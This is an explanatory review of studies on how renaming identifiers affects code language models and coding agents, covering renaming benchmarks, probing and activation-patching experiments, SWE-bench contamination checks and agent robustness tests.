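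Training can also improve tracing directly. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* describes an experiment with CWM, a model trained partly on step-by-step records of running Python programs. In an 8-billion-parameter version, adding these records raised accuracy on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, was almost unchanged, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

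## Does a drop after renaming mean the model has not learned structure?

A drop after renaming shows that the model relied on something the renaming changed. It may have relied on something other than the names' meaning, and it may still have learned a good deal about the code's structure. In the output-prediction tests, for example, look-alike names reduced GPT-4o's performance far more than misleading ones did, perhaps because the model mixed up the variables. There are at least five possible explanations for a drop, and they predict different results.

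| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| The renaming removed a useful clue | Neutral names lower the score where names add evidence, and hardly matter where the code alone settles the answer |
| The model followed a false clue | Misleading names do more harm than neutral ones, and the wrong answers match what the names suggest |
| The new strings are unfamiliar or split into more tokens | Odd spellings hurt even when the words stay the same, and the errors have no particular direction |
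| The model no longer recognised a memorised item | The drop is concentrated on items from the training data, and the original names can trigger an old answer even after the input changes |
| The model never learned the structure | The model does badly with neutral names even where the code settles the answer, and it ignores changes to the code when the names stay the same |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. A test can't separate them if it uses only one kind of replacement name or records only whether each answer was right.

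Budiman and Minku's design-pattern detectors are the closest example of models that had not learned structure, because after training on the original code they could not use much of the information that remained in the renamed files. But each detector was built on a pre-trained encoder, which may still have represented the structure.

### Neutral and misleading names on three tasks

Shen and colleagues call their renaming test Face/Off, because it changes a program's "face" and leaves its behaviour alone. They ran it on several tasks, including these three:

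- In *matching*, a model sees a function and a description and decides whether they belong together. Half of the descriptions belong to other functions, so guessing would score 50%.
- In *search*, a model ranks functions against an English description, and the score is again the mean reciprocal rank.
- In *completion*, a model finishes a partly written function without seeing a description of the problem, and the researchers run the result.

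| Task | Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Matching | LLaMA3-70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Search | Text-embedding-3 (OpenAI) | 91.5 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
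| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion | LLaMA3-70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Misleading names lowered scores more than neutral names in every row. On matching, scores fell by 5 to 11 points with neutral names and by 17 to 23 with misleading names. On search, they fell by 14 to 20 points with neutral names and by 44 to 56 with misleading names. Neither kind of name describes the code correctly, so the gap suggests that the models sometimes relied on the false information in the misleading names.

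The smaller drop with neutral names is consistent with the model losing a useful clue. Matching and search both compare code with English, and names supply much of the English in the code. In completion, the model continues code from code, and neutral names reduce performance much less.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2's completion score rose from 86.2% to 89.4% when descriptive names were removed. The published percentages are consistent with about 254 completions per condition, so the gain is only about eight completions and could be chance. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model needed descriptive names to continue the code. It is also evidence against memorisation that depends on names. The problems come from HumanEval, a public benchmark, and removing the names should have hurt a model that used them to recall the solutions. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that contamination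 could affect their results but don't control for it.

GPT-3.5-turbo's matching score fell because it rejected more of the correct descriptions. It accepted 56.5% of them with the original names, 35.2% with neutral names and 15.0% with misleading names, while rejecting at least 99% of the wrong descriptions every time. Its final score of 57.2% is close to the guessing rate, but it came from answering "no" to almost everything. LLaMA3 began to accept wrong descriptions, and the share it rejected fell from 100% to 81.9% with misleading names.

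The table's matching score for GPT-3.5-turbo with neutral names is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives it as 71.5%, the score its main results list for close synonyms, so the researchers may have swapped the two scores. With either figure, the score for neutral names falls between the scores for original and misleading names.

### Choosing between two descriptions

A model that answers "no" more often after renaming may have become more cautious about strange-looking code. The two-description test shows whether the misleading names pull the model towards a particular wrong answer. It sets the correct description against the description of the donor, the function that supplied the names.

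| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Neutral names barely changed the accuracy of the three stronger models, but misleading names lowered it by 20 to 25 percentage points, or 21% to 26% of their original accuracy. If renaming alone had caused the drop, neutral names should have lowered accuracy too, so this difference is the study's clearest evidence for a directional effect.

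The results also suggest that these models had learned some structure. A model that relied only on names would have chosen the donor's description almost every time and scored close to zero with misleading names. The three stronger models still chose correctly about three times in four. GPT-3.5-turbo's score of 52.4% is harder to interpret, because the model could have been following the names half the time or guessing. It had also lost 11 points with neutral names, so at least part of its drop had a cause other than following misleading names.

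Face/Off's neutral renaming normally keeps the names of external functions, so a call to something like `json.loads` still reveals part of a function's purpose. The models' near-perfect scores with neutral names therefore don't prove that they worked from structure alone.

The size of a drop also depends on the question format. With neutral names, LLaMA3 lost 6 points when it had to accept or reject a single description, but none when it could compare two. Much of its drop on matching may therefore reflect a stricter standard for answering "yes" rather than a failure to identify which description fitted better.

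Shen and colleagues found the same effect in written summaries. With misleading names, the models' summaries resembled the donor's description more than a random one, though they stayed closer to the correct description. In a completion example, the original function computed the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. When the function was called `even_odd_count` and the mean was stored in `even_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, even though the line directly above still computed the mean. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

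Some names can mislead a model more than others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes a case in which a model misstated the upper limit of a range in some code. It made the mistake about 87% of the time when the parameters were called `max` and `min`, 57% with `upper` and `lower`, 20% with `range` and `offset`, and even less often with neutral names. Unfamiliarity can't explain these differences, since all of these names are ordinary words in code.

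However, summaries are a poor test of whether a model has learned structure. Shen and colleagues scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 on the original code and 15.0 with neutral names. It also scored 15.0 when the researchers kept the original names but randomly shuffled every token in the function. Destroying the structure therefore lowered the score about as much as removing the descriptive names. A model could score moderately well by naming the right topic, even if it couldn't follow the code.

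### When nearby code settles the answer

Names are legitimate evidence in matching, search and summarisation, so a model that uses them isn't necessarily making a mistake. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control task in which the model doesn't need the name. The model has to give the type of one variable, such as whole number, text or list, and the surrounding code determines the answer.

```python
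labels = 0
for row in rows:
    labels = labels + 1
```

The name `labels` suggests a list, but the variable starts at 0 and goes up by 1, so it has to be a whole number.

The researchers selected 317 such variables from 217 Python projects and removed comments and annotations that revealed the type. In each case, they changed only that variable's name, either to a neutral placeholder or to a real name that usually goes with a different type. The model chose each variable's type from 15 options.

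| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Renaming did not significantly change any model's score from its score with the original name. The only significant difference was between the two kinds of new name, where GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with neutral ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if misleading names hurt performance. Misleading names had lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 21 points on matching, but they lowered it by only 1.5 points here.

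This supports the view that names matter less when the code supplies the answer, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In the other tasks, Shen and colleagues renamed everything they could, whereas here they changed one name and left the surrounding names unchanged. In the example above, `row` and `rows` would still be informative. Most of the variables also had simple types, which the models handled easily under any name. And misleading names did lower accuracy on some output-prediction tests, where the code fully determines the answer but the model has to follow several steps to reach it. Names may matter most when the answer is hard to work out from the code.

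Face/Off dates from 2026, but the newest models in it came out in 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The direction of the effect still holds in at least one setting, as the NameTrap test of six current coding agents also found that chosen names did far more harm than neutral ones.

### Strange spellings and longer tokens

Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and random names usually split into more tokens than familiar names do. Renaming can therefore affect a model even if the model doesn't use the names' meanings.

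*TokDrift* (2025) isolates this effect by changing the style of a name but keeping its words, as when `max_price` becomes `maxPrice`. Its sensitivity measure reflects how often such a rewrite changes a model's result. Sensitivity averaged 9.26% for changes to naming style and 8.29% for changes to spacing, which don't alter the names. Some of the changed answers in any renaming test therefore probably come from how the text splits into tokens. Familiarity may also contribute, because the rewritten names depart from the programming language's usual style.

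Splitting into more tokens can't explain why misleading names do more harm than neutral ones, unless the misleading names also split into more tokens than the neutral ones. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* by matching the token counts. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. One function checks whether a number is even. Its second version changes "even" to "odd" in a name or comment but keeps the code. The third keeps the words but replaces a 0 with a 1 in the code, so that the function detects odd numbers. In every pair, the changed parts split into the same number of tokens.

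Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to predict the output of code. When the names and comments agreed with the code, the models were right 73% to 89% of the time. When they conflicted, accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and up to 49% of a model's answers matched what the misleading words suggested. Changing the code lowered accuracy at least as much as changing the words. The versions with changed code kept every original name and comment, so unfamiliar strings can't explain those errors. The models missed the change in the code because the familiar words were still there.

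The size of the drop is inflated, because the researchers kept a function only if the conflict had fooled at least one of the four models. Some of the conflicts also involved comments, so the figure doesn't apply to names alone. But the selection can't explain why every model did significantly worse on both kinds of conflict. When the models wrote tests for the functions, many of the expected values also matched the misleading words. Some of the correct tests, up to 15% of the total, used only inputs for which both readings of the function gave the same result, so a programmer who ran them would not have noticed the conflict.

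To see where the conflict took effect, Abdelsalam and colleagues used *activation patching*. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of steps called layers. The researchers ran a model on two versions of a function and saved these numbers. They then ran one version again, replaced the numbers for a single token at a single layer with those from the other version, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other answer. A score of 1 means the preference moved all the way.

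Replacing the changed word had nearly the full effect, but only in the early layers, typically around layer 2 of 28 or 32. In the middle layers, around 10 or 11, a few other tokens carried about half of the effect. In the example with even numbers, one of these was the 0 in the code's check. By layers 23 to 26, the full effect had reached the last token, from which the model produces its answer. The misleading word had therefore changed how the model represented a piece of the code well before the model began to answer. The method shows where the influence passes, but not what computation the model performs there.

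### What the internal numbers contain

Researchers can also test whether a model represents the structure internally, regardless of its answer. A common method is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, those numbers contain information about the property.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) built probes for *variable roles*, eleven common jobs that a variable can have in a program. In the function `largest`, the variable `best` keeps the highest value so far, a role called "most-wanted holder". In `average_price`, the variable `total` adds up values and is a "gatherer". These roles depend on how the code updates a variable, so renaming the variable should not change them.

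The probes had to distinguish variables with a given role from similar variables without it, in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They scored about 91% on AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random variable with the role above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. On a smaller set of pairs, giving the variables neutral names lowered the probes' score by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. A simple classifier given only the variable's name fell from 60% to 49% on the same pairs, which confirms that the renaming removed that clue.

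The researchers renamed only the variable in question and left the other names and the comments unchanged. If `best` becomes `var0`, a function called `largest` still suggests what the variable is for.

A harder test changed the code so that the variable no longer had its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text of the code. But when used as yes-or-no classifiers, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The probes picked up information about what the code does, along with a good deal about what such code usually looks like.

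Ahmed, Yu and colleagues tested whether models had learned structure without training a probe. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023), they hid a comparison operator in a Java method and had a model fill the gap, a task close to its original training. Suppose a method returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise. If you swap the two branches, the operator must become `!=` to preserve the method's behavior. A model gets credit only if it fills the gap correctly in both versions, so always choosing the more common operator would score zero.

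GraphCodeBERT got both versions right in 65.2% of cases, and in 64.6% after the researchers gave the local variables neutral names. RoBERTa, which was trained on ordinary text, got both right in under 2% of cases with or without renaming. In a second test, the researchers swapped the two sides of a comparison, so that `a < b` became `b > a`, and GraphCodeBERT's score fell from roughly 90% to 86.1%.

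Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. After the renaming, 83% of the conditions in the first test did not appear in the training data in either version, and GraphCodeBERT still got both versions right in about 60% of those cases.

When fine-tuned for other tasks, the same pre-trained model lost about half its score after renaming, both on code search with misleading names and on design-pattern detection with random ones. These results don't contradict those of Ahmed and colleagues, because filling in an operator is a much narrower task and they left method names and calls unchanged. Together, the results show that a large drop on one task is weak evidence about what a model has learned in general.

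### Why a model may not use what it contains

A probe is a separate classifier trained to find one kind of information. The model may not use that information when it answers, because its later layers may ignore it or give more weight to something else.

This could produce the Face/Off results. Suppose a model chooses between two descriptions by adding up points of evidence. The code's structure gives the correct description 2 points, and the names give 3 points to whichever description they suggest.

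| Names | Correct description | Donor's description | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | Correct |
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | Correct |
| Misleading | 2 | 3 | Wrong |

The model has the same structural evidence in every row, and a probe could detect it each time. The model fails in the last row because it gives the names too much weight. If it had learned no structure, it would have to guess when the names are neutral, but LLaMA3, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 99% in that case.

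One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to change that information and see how the output changes. Vasson and colleagues strengthened or removed internal features associated with variable roles while models wrote short programs. Removing a feature often made the role disappear from the program, but usually broke the program too. In the largest model, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, and only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Changing random features worked about as well by this standard, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the models use these features to decide what a variable should do.

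Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, had more success, but mainly with one kind of name. They took programs in which two small code models correctly predicted a variable's type, and edited each program without changing its behaviour until the model got the type wrong. In one case, renaming a variable from `config` to `__tmp0` was enough. They then averaged the difference between the model's internal numbers before and after such edits, and added this average to its internal numbers when it processed other edited programs, a technique called *activation steering*.

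The researchers selected only cases the models got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. When the edits renamed *types*, such as a class called `Point`, steering restored 69% to 90% of the correct answers, while a random adjustment of the internal numbers restored 7% to 11%. An adjustment computed from TypeScript also restored 85% of the answers in Python. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models could still predict the types but could no longer identify the task, because the edited code differed too much from their training data.

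The evidence is much weaker for renamed *variables*. Steering restored 20% to 29% of the answers, while random adjustments restored 9% to 26%. In one comparison, steering restored 29% and random adjustments restored 26%. Random adjustments probably worked this often because the researchers stopped editing as soon as the model failed, so many of the wrong answers may have been close calls that any small adjustment could reverse.

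A model's output can also contain correct information that the model didn't apply. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to make obfuscated code (code deliberately made hard to read) readable again. The obfuscated code contained wrong names. The model usually kept them, but in 15 of 17 runs on one program it also wrote comments that correctly described what the code did. When the code was readable from the start, the model corrected the wrong names. It also used mostly correct names when asked to write a new program instead of recovering the old one.

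The model may have reasonably interpreted the request as asking it to keep the names, since someone who wants to recover the original code may want its original names too. The study covers only two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo, who knew which names were wrong, scored the comments alone. But a failure to understand the code clearly wasn't why the model kept the wrong names.

Telling a model about the problem, or training it on neutral names, reduced the effect of misleading names in Face/Off but didn't remove it.

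### Are human programmers misled too?

Wrong names can also affect people who know how code works. Nguyen, Le and colleagues tested the 50 students whose scores appeared beside those of the small reasoning models in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026). But the students' accuracy barely fell. Each version of the code received about 120 answers, so even the 2.4-point drop with misleading names amounts to roughly three answers and could easily be chance.

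The effect on time was clearer. Students averaged 140 seconds per question on the original code and about a minute longer on the altered versions, which included code with rearranged control flow as well as code with new names. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a switch from quick recognition to careful tracing. The small reasoning models showed no such slowdown when names were misleading. The original code probably gave students less help than ordinary code would, because the researchers had already replaced every function's name with `myFunct`.

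The effect of misleading names may depend on experience. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen report that beginners fell from 34% with the original names to 26% with misleading ones, while the most experienced students rose from 40% to 56%. These groups were small, and it would be surprising if misleading names really helped the experienced students.

Original variable names can be less helpful than neutral ones. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which programmers read real functions either with their original variable names or with the variables renamed a, b, c and so on. Some of the original names misled readers so badly that single letters would have been better. When a model does better with neutral names, poor original names are one possible reason.

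## Do coding agents that can search and run a repository still depend on names?

In most of the tests so far, the model received the code it needed along with the question. A coding agent has to find that code first, and it searches largely by name, so names could matter more to it. But it can also run the program to check its work, and test results don't depend on what the variables are called, so names could also matter less.

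The standard test for coding agents is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues (mostly bug reports) from public software projects. As *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains, the agent receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and must write a patch that resolves the issue. An attempt succeeds if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by hand. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) lists Django, scikit-learn and SymPy among the benchmark's projects.

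Suppose an issue reports that `average_price` crashes on an empty list. An agent might find the faulty file, `shop.py`, by searching the repository for that name, then add a check for empty lists and run the tests.

### How much of the search depends on file names

Agents often need to search very little. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RepoMirage* that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three files in 88.0%. They also cite earlier research in which models identified the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy without seeing how the repository was organised.

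In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) tested the search step separately. For each issue, a keyword search picked 100 candidate files. A model then ranked them using the issue, each file's path (its folders and file name) and up to 50 lines from the top of the file. The researchers changed only the paths that the model saw.

They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-14B, one with the opening lines of code and one without. With the original paths, the two copies ranked the right file first 57.0% and 55.7% of the time. With meaningless paths, the copy that could see code scored 39.7% and the other 0.3%. The first copy had learned to use the code, but its score on the original paths barely showed it.

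Even a model that was given the code often relied on the file path when the two conflicted. The researchers took cases in which the model had ranked the right file first and swapped that file's path with a random candidate's. After the swap, the model ranked the other file first 63.4% of the time.

Ordinary renaming had a much smaller effect. In 862 issues, the project had renamed the faulty file at some point in its history. Showing the model the file's oldest path lowered its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 16 to 21 points when the researchers replaced every path. These models could only rank files, whereas an agent can open a file, see that it is the wrong one and try another.

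### Renaming everything the agent sees

SchrodingerRepo, the test from a different team, Chen and colleagues, that renames `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, evaluates agents that can search and run a repository. Its translator works in both directions, so an agent can search for `LedgerSuite` and run the code as usual, and its patch is tested in the original repository.

Renaming is one of four changes that the researchers tested separately and together:

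- A language model rewrites the issue in different words, and a second model checks that no necessary information is missing.
- The translator renames the project's files, folders, classes, functions and module-level variables.
- A tool reorders the functions and classes within a file, keeping each definition ahead of any code that needs it during loading.
- A coding agent rewrites the code near the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way, with the bug still in it.

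The researchers made three versions of each task for each kind of change and ran each agent once on each version. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
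| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single change. This may be partly because renaming affected the whole repository, whereas the reordering and rewriting affected only files that the reference fix changes. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% with all four changes, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

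The number of actions the agents took changed more than their scores did. This table shows the average per task, where an action is a command such as a search or an edit.

| Model | Original | Names changed | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 14.9 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.2 | 98.1 | 99.8 |

Renaming by itself produced all of GPT-5.1's extra actions and about 97% of DeepSeek's. It produced only about 43% of GPT-5.4-mini's, but that was still more than any other single change. Longer runs also use more input tokens per step, because the model rereads the earlier steps every time. DeepSeek processed about 1.0 million input tokens per task with the original names and 3.3 million with the new ones.

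With all four changes in place, the agents spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring the repository and the rest editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched files. DeepSeek also ran many small pieces of code to see how the program behaved. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of exploration protects an agent's score. DeepSeek did lose less of its original score to renaming (8%) than GPT-5.4-mini (14%) or GPT-5.1 (17%). But it was also the strongest of the three models, which could explain the difference equally well.

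Another possible cause of DeepSeek's failures is the researchers' limit of 250 actions per run. Runs averaged 98 actions per task after renaming, so some could have reached the limit before the agent finished.

Renaming can also make an agent take many more actions while barely changing its score. On 144 questions about how three repositories work, DeepSeek took 41% more actions after renaming, but its score fell only from 73.0 to 72.5. Measuring only the score would have missed almost all of this effect. GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more actions, and its score fell by about 4 points.

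### From 37 actions to 217

One Django bug shows how agents use the extra actions. Django automatically creates methods, such as `get_status_display`, that return a readable label for a field. The bug was that Django overwrote programmers' custom versions of these methods with its own.

With the original names, the agent listed the repository's contents and searched the folder `django/db/models/` for method names of this form. The search returned two files. In one, the agent found the line that installs the method without checking whether the class already has one. It added the check and finished after 37 actions.

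In the altered repository, the same code was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`, and the methods had names like `render_status_label`. The agent listed every Python file, looked through the top-level folders, and searched the source code and tests for anything related to display. After finding the right code, it read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration files, and built a small example to reproduce the bug. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

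The new names in this example still describe the code reasonably well. "Storage engine" is a fair name for a database layer, and "renders a label" is close in meaning to the original method name. Less descriptive names are therefore a poor explanation for the 180 extra actions. More likely, the agent had already learned where this kind of code is in Django and could not use that knowledge once the folders were renamed. This is a single example that the researchers chose, and its increase is far above the average.

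### Had the models seen the tasks before?

SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to *contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data, because its issues and their fixes have been public for years. To test for contamination, Chen and colleagues gave each model a task's identification number and a few pieces of the issue, without any files, and gradually revealed more. Experts then checked whether the model's output contained details of the task that the prompt had not mentioned.

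Every model did this on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which an experienced Django programmer might also do. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which is much harder to explain without memorisation.

*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that models apply a memorised patch to the wrong code when they fail to locate the bug. Renaming could make the bug harder to locate, and so make a memorised fix less useful even if the model still recalls it.

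If renaming hurts because it removes familiarity, it should do little harm on tasks that are new to the model. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.27% of them both in the original repositories and with all four changes. The researchers conclude that their changes remove familiar cues and don't make the tasks themselves harder.

This is weaker evidence than the identical percentages suggest, because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same four changes had lowered this model's score by a relative 24%, which here would be four or five tasks. Even if the changes had caused five new failures and no new successes, an exact McNemar's test would give a p-value of 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The control could therefore miss a moderate drop, and it covers only one model.

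The number of actions is better evidence, since every run contributes to it. The four changes raised GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks. If the new names simply made code harder to read and search, we would expect a more similar increase on both. Even before the changes, the model took more actions on the new tasks (15.8 against 11.3), perhaps because it had less prior knowledge to rely on. But the two sets differ in more than age, since the new tasks were much harder for this model and may come from less famous projects.

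### When a model remembers the library

If the tasks are new, a model can't have memorized their fixes, but it may still have learned a lot about a project such as Django during training.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested this second kind of memory by asking models to update code from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a data validation library. The models had no files or tools, so they had to rely on what they remembered. When the researchers renamed the library's functions and classes, 66 of 70 attempts by seven models passed exactly the same 24 of the 79 tests. The models had apparently memorised much the same facts about the library, which the renaming made useless to all of them.

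Reading can replace this kind of memory. The researchers also invented four libraries that no model could have seen. None of 154 attempts to update code for them succeeded from memory alone. When the prompt included the new rules and the source files, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. Similarly, in SchrodingerRepo, agents that could no longer rely on memory read more and still solved most of the tasks they had solved before. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that what an agent reads on SWE-bench doesn't predict whether it succeeds, probably because the models already know these repositories.

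### Mixing renaming with other rewrites

Mahmud and colleagues ran agents 17,280 times on 54 tasks. They combined four models with two *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. The simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching and editing and can hand parts of the job to other agents. The researchers tested all eight combinations on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Pro, making 16 set-ups.

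The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 set-ups, but the drop was statistically clear in only 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of that drop.

No model was consistently the most robust, and a model's result in one harness was a poor guide to its result in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost only 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, making it one of the most robust models, but it lost the most with OpenCode (5.2 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop of the study with mini-SWE-agent but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode.

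The drop of 6.7 points measures something different from the 6.0 to 7.4 points lost to renaming in SchrodingerRepo, although the figures are similar. Each altered repository in Mahmud and colleagues' study combines three kinds of rewrite drawn at random from 14, only one of which is renaming, so a repository has a 3/14 chance (about 21%) of including any renaming. To cause the whole drop by itself, renaming would have to have lowered scores by about 31 points each time it appeared, and it could also have had no effect.

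The renaming was also mild, because the strict renamer changes only some local variables and not the names of functions, classes and files, which an agent is most likely to search for. Other rewrites interfered with searching much more directly by adding unused text or methods that contained words from the issue. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the issue, and several of these decoys misled it. In another, Kimi K2.5 wrongly attributed a failed test to a piece of text that the researchers had split in two, and submitted a faulty patch.

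The researchers describe a follow-up that would apply each kind of rewrite separately, but they have not run it. Their current figures can't show how much of the drop comes from names.

On SWE-bench Verified, these rewrites also raised the average number of steps in successful runs by at most 9.9%, and the cost by at most 23.0%. Renaming whole repositories in SchrodingerRepo had a much larger effect, raising the number of actions by 33% to 112%. The models and tasks differ, but the names of files, classes and functions plausibly matter more to a search than the names of local variables.

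Similarly, *RepoMirage* provides little evidence about renaming alone, because Li and colleagues designed its changes to test whether agents can connect information across files. The changes lowered the average success rate of eight models from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. One change renames the faulty file, but it also puts a module with the old name in its place and adds fake files nearby. The other two hide where imported code comes from and move constants into separate files.

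### Renaming without a measurable drop

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) tested renaming separately and found no clear effect. This master's thesis from Delft University of Technology ran two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 25 tasks from two Java projects. A language model generated new names that still described the code, and a tool renamed about 900 identifiers per task. Each agent attempted each version of a task ten times.

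After renaming, Claude Code's average score rose by 2.6 points and Codex's fell by 0.3, and neither change was statistically significant. The number of tool calls changed by no more than 2%. Repeating a task under the same conditions changed the score more than renaming did, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

Drăgoi attributes the stable scores to the agents' ability to run tests and correct their mistakes. That may be right, but the agents in SchrodingerRepo could also run tests and still lost 6 to 7 points. The choice of new names may explain more of the difference, because Drăgoi's were close in meaning to the originals and an agent could still search for words that describe the problem. The renaming also covered only the files in the reference fix and files up to two links away, which left familiar names elsewhere in the repository.

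The scoring could also have hidden some failures. Drăgoi recorded the share of a task's tests that passed, and most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests. An agent could fail to fix the bug and still score well, because most of the tests probably check parts of the program that already worked. When the code compiled, scores were around 94% with or without renaming. SWE-bench, by contrast, counts an attempt as a failure if even one required test fails.

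Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Capture the Flags*, using security puzzles in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a program. They tested 13 combinations of model and settings, all with tools, and found them "remarkably robust" to renaming and to added code. Combined changes and heavier obfuscation did lower performance. The puzzles probably require less searching than a repository the size of Django, so names would have fewer opportunities to matter.

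### Newer agents

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2. The agents had to find a security flaw in a C or C++ project and produce an input that triggers it. They could search and read the code but were instructed not to compile or run it.

The researchers collected common changes from the histories of real projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and applied them to the test projects without removing the flaw. Across nine combinations of model and harness, the average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% after these changes. Six simpler changes from earlier robustness tests lowered it to 26.9%.

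Renaming plays only a small part in these averages. When the researchers collected the natural changes, they told the language model sorting them to ignore edits that only changed names. One of the 21 final changes is still called "Rename with Alias". It lowered the average success rate to about 17%, close to the average for all 21. Several changes that mainly restructure the code lowered the rate at least as much, so the overall drop is not specific to names.

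Identifier renaming is also one of the six simpler changes, and it hurt performance more than most of the others. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Codex harness, fell from 63.3% to 30.0%. The coding agent that renamed the identifiers tended to choose misleading names, and the attacking agent could not run the code to see what it did. When the researchers told the attacking agent about the changes and let it rewrite the code first, it recovered much of what it had lost to the simpler changes. Judging by the scores, the main experiment probably used only about ten tasks with three runs each, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain.

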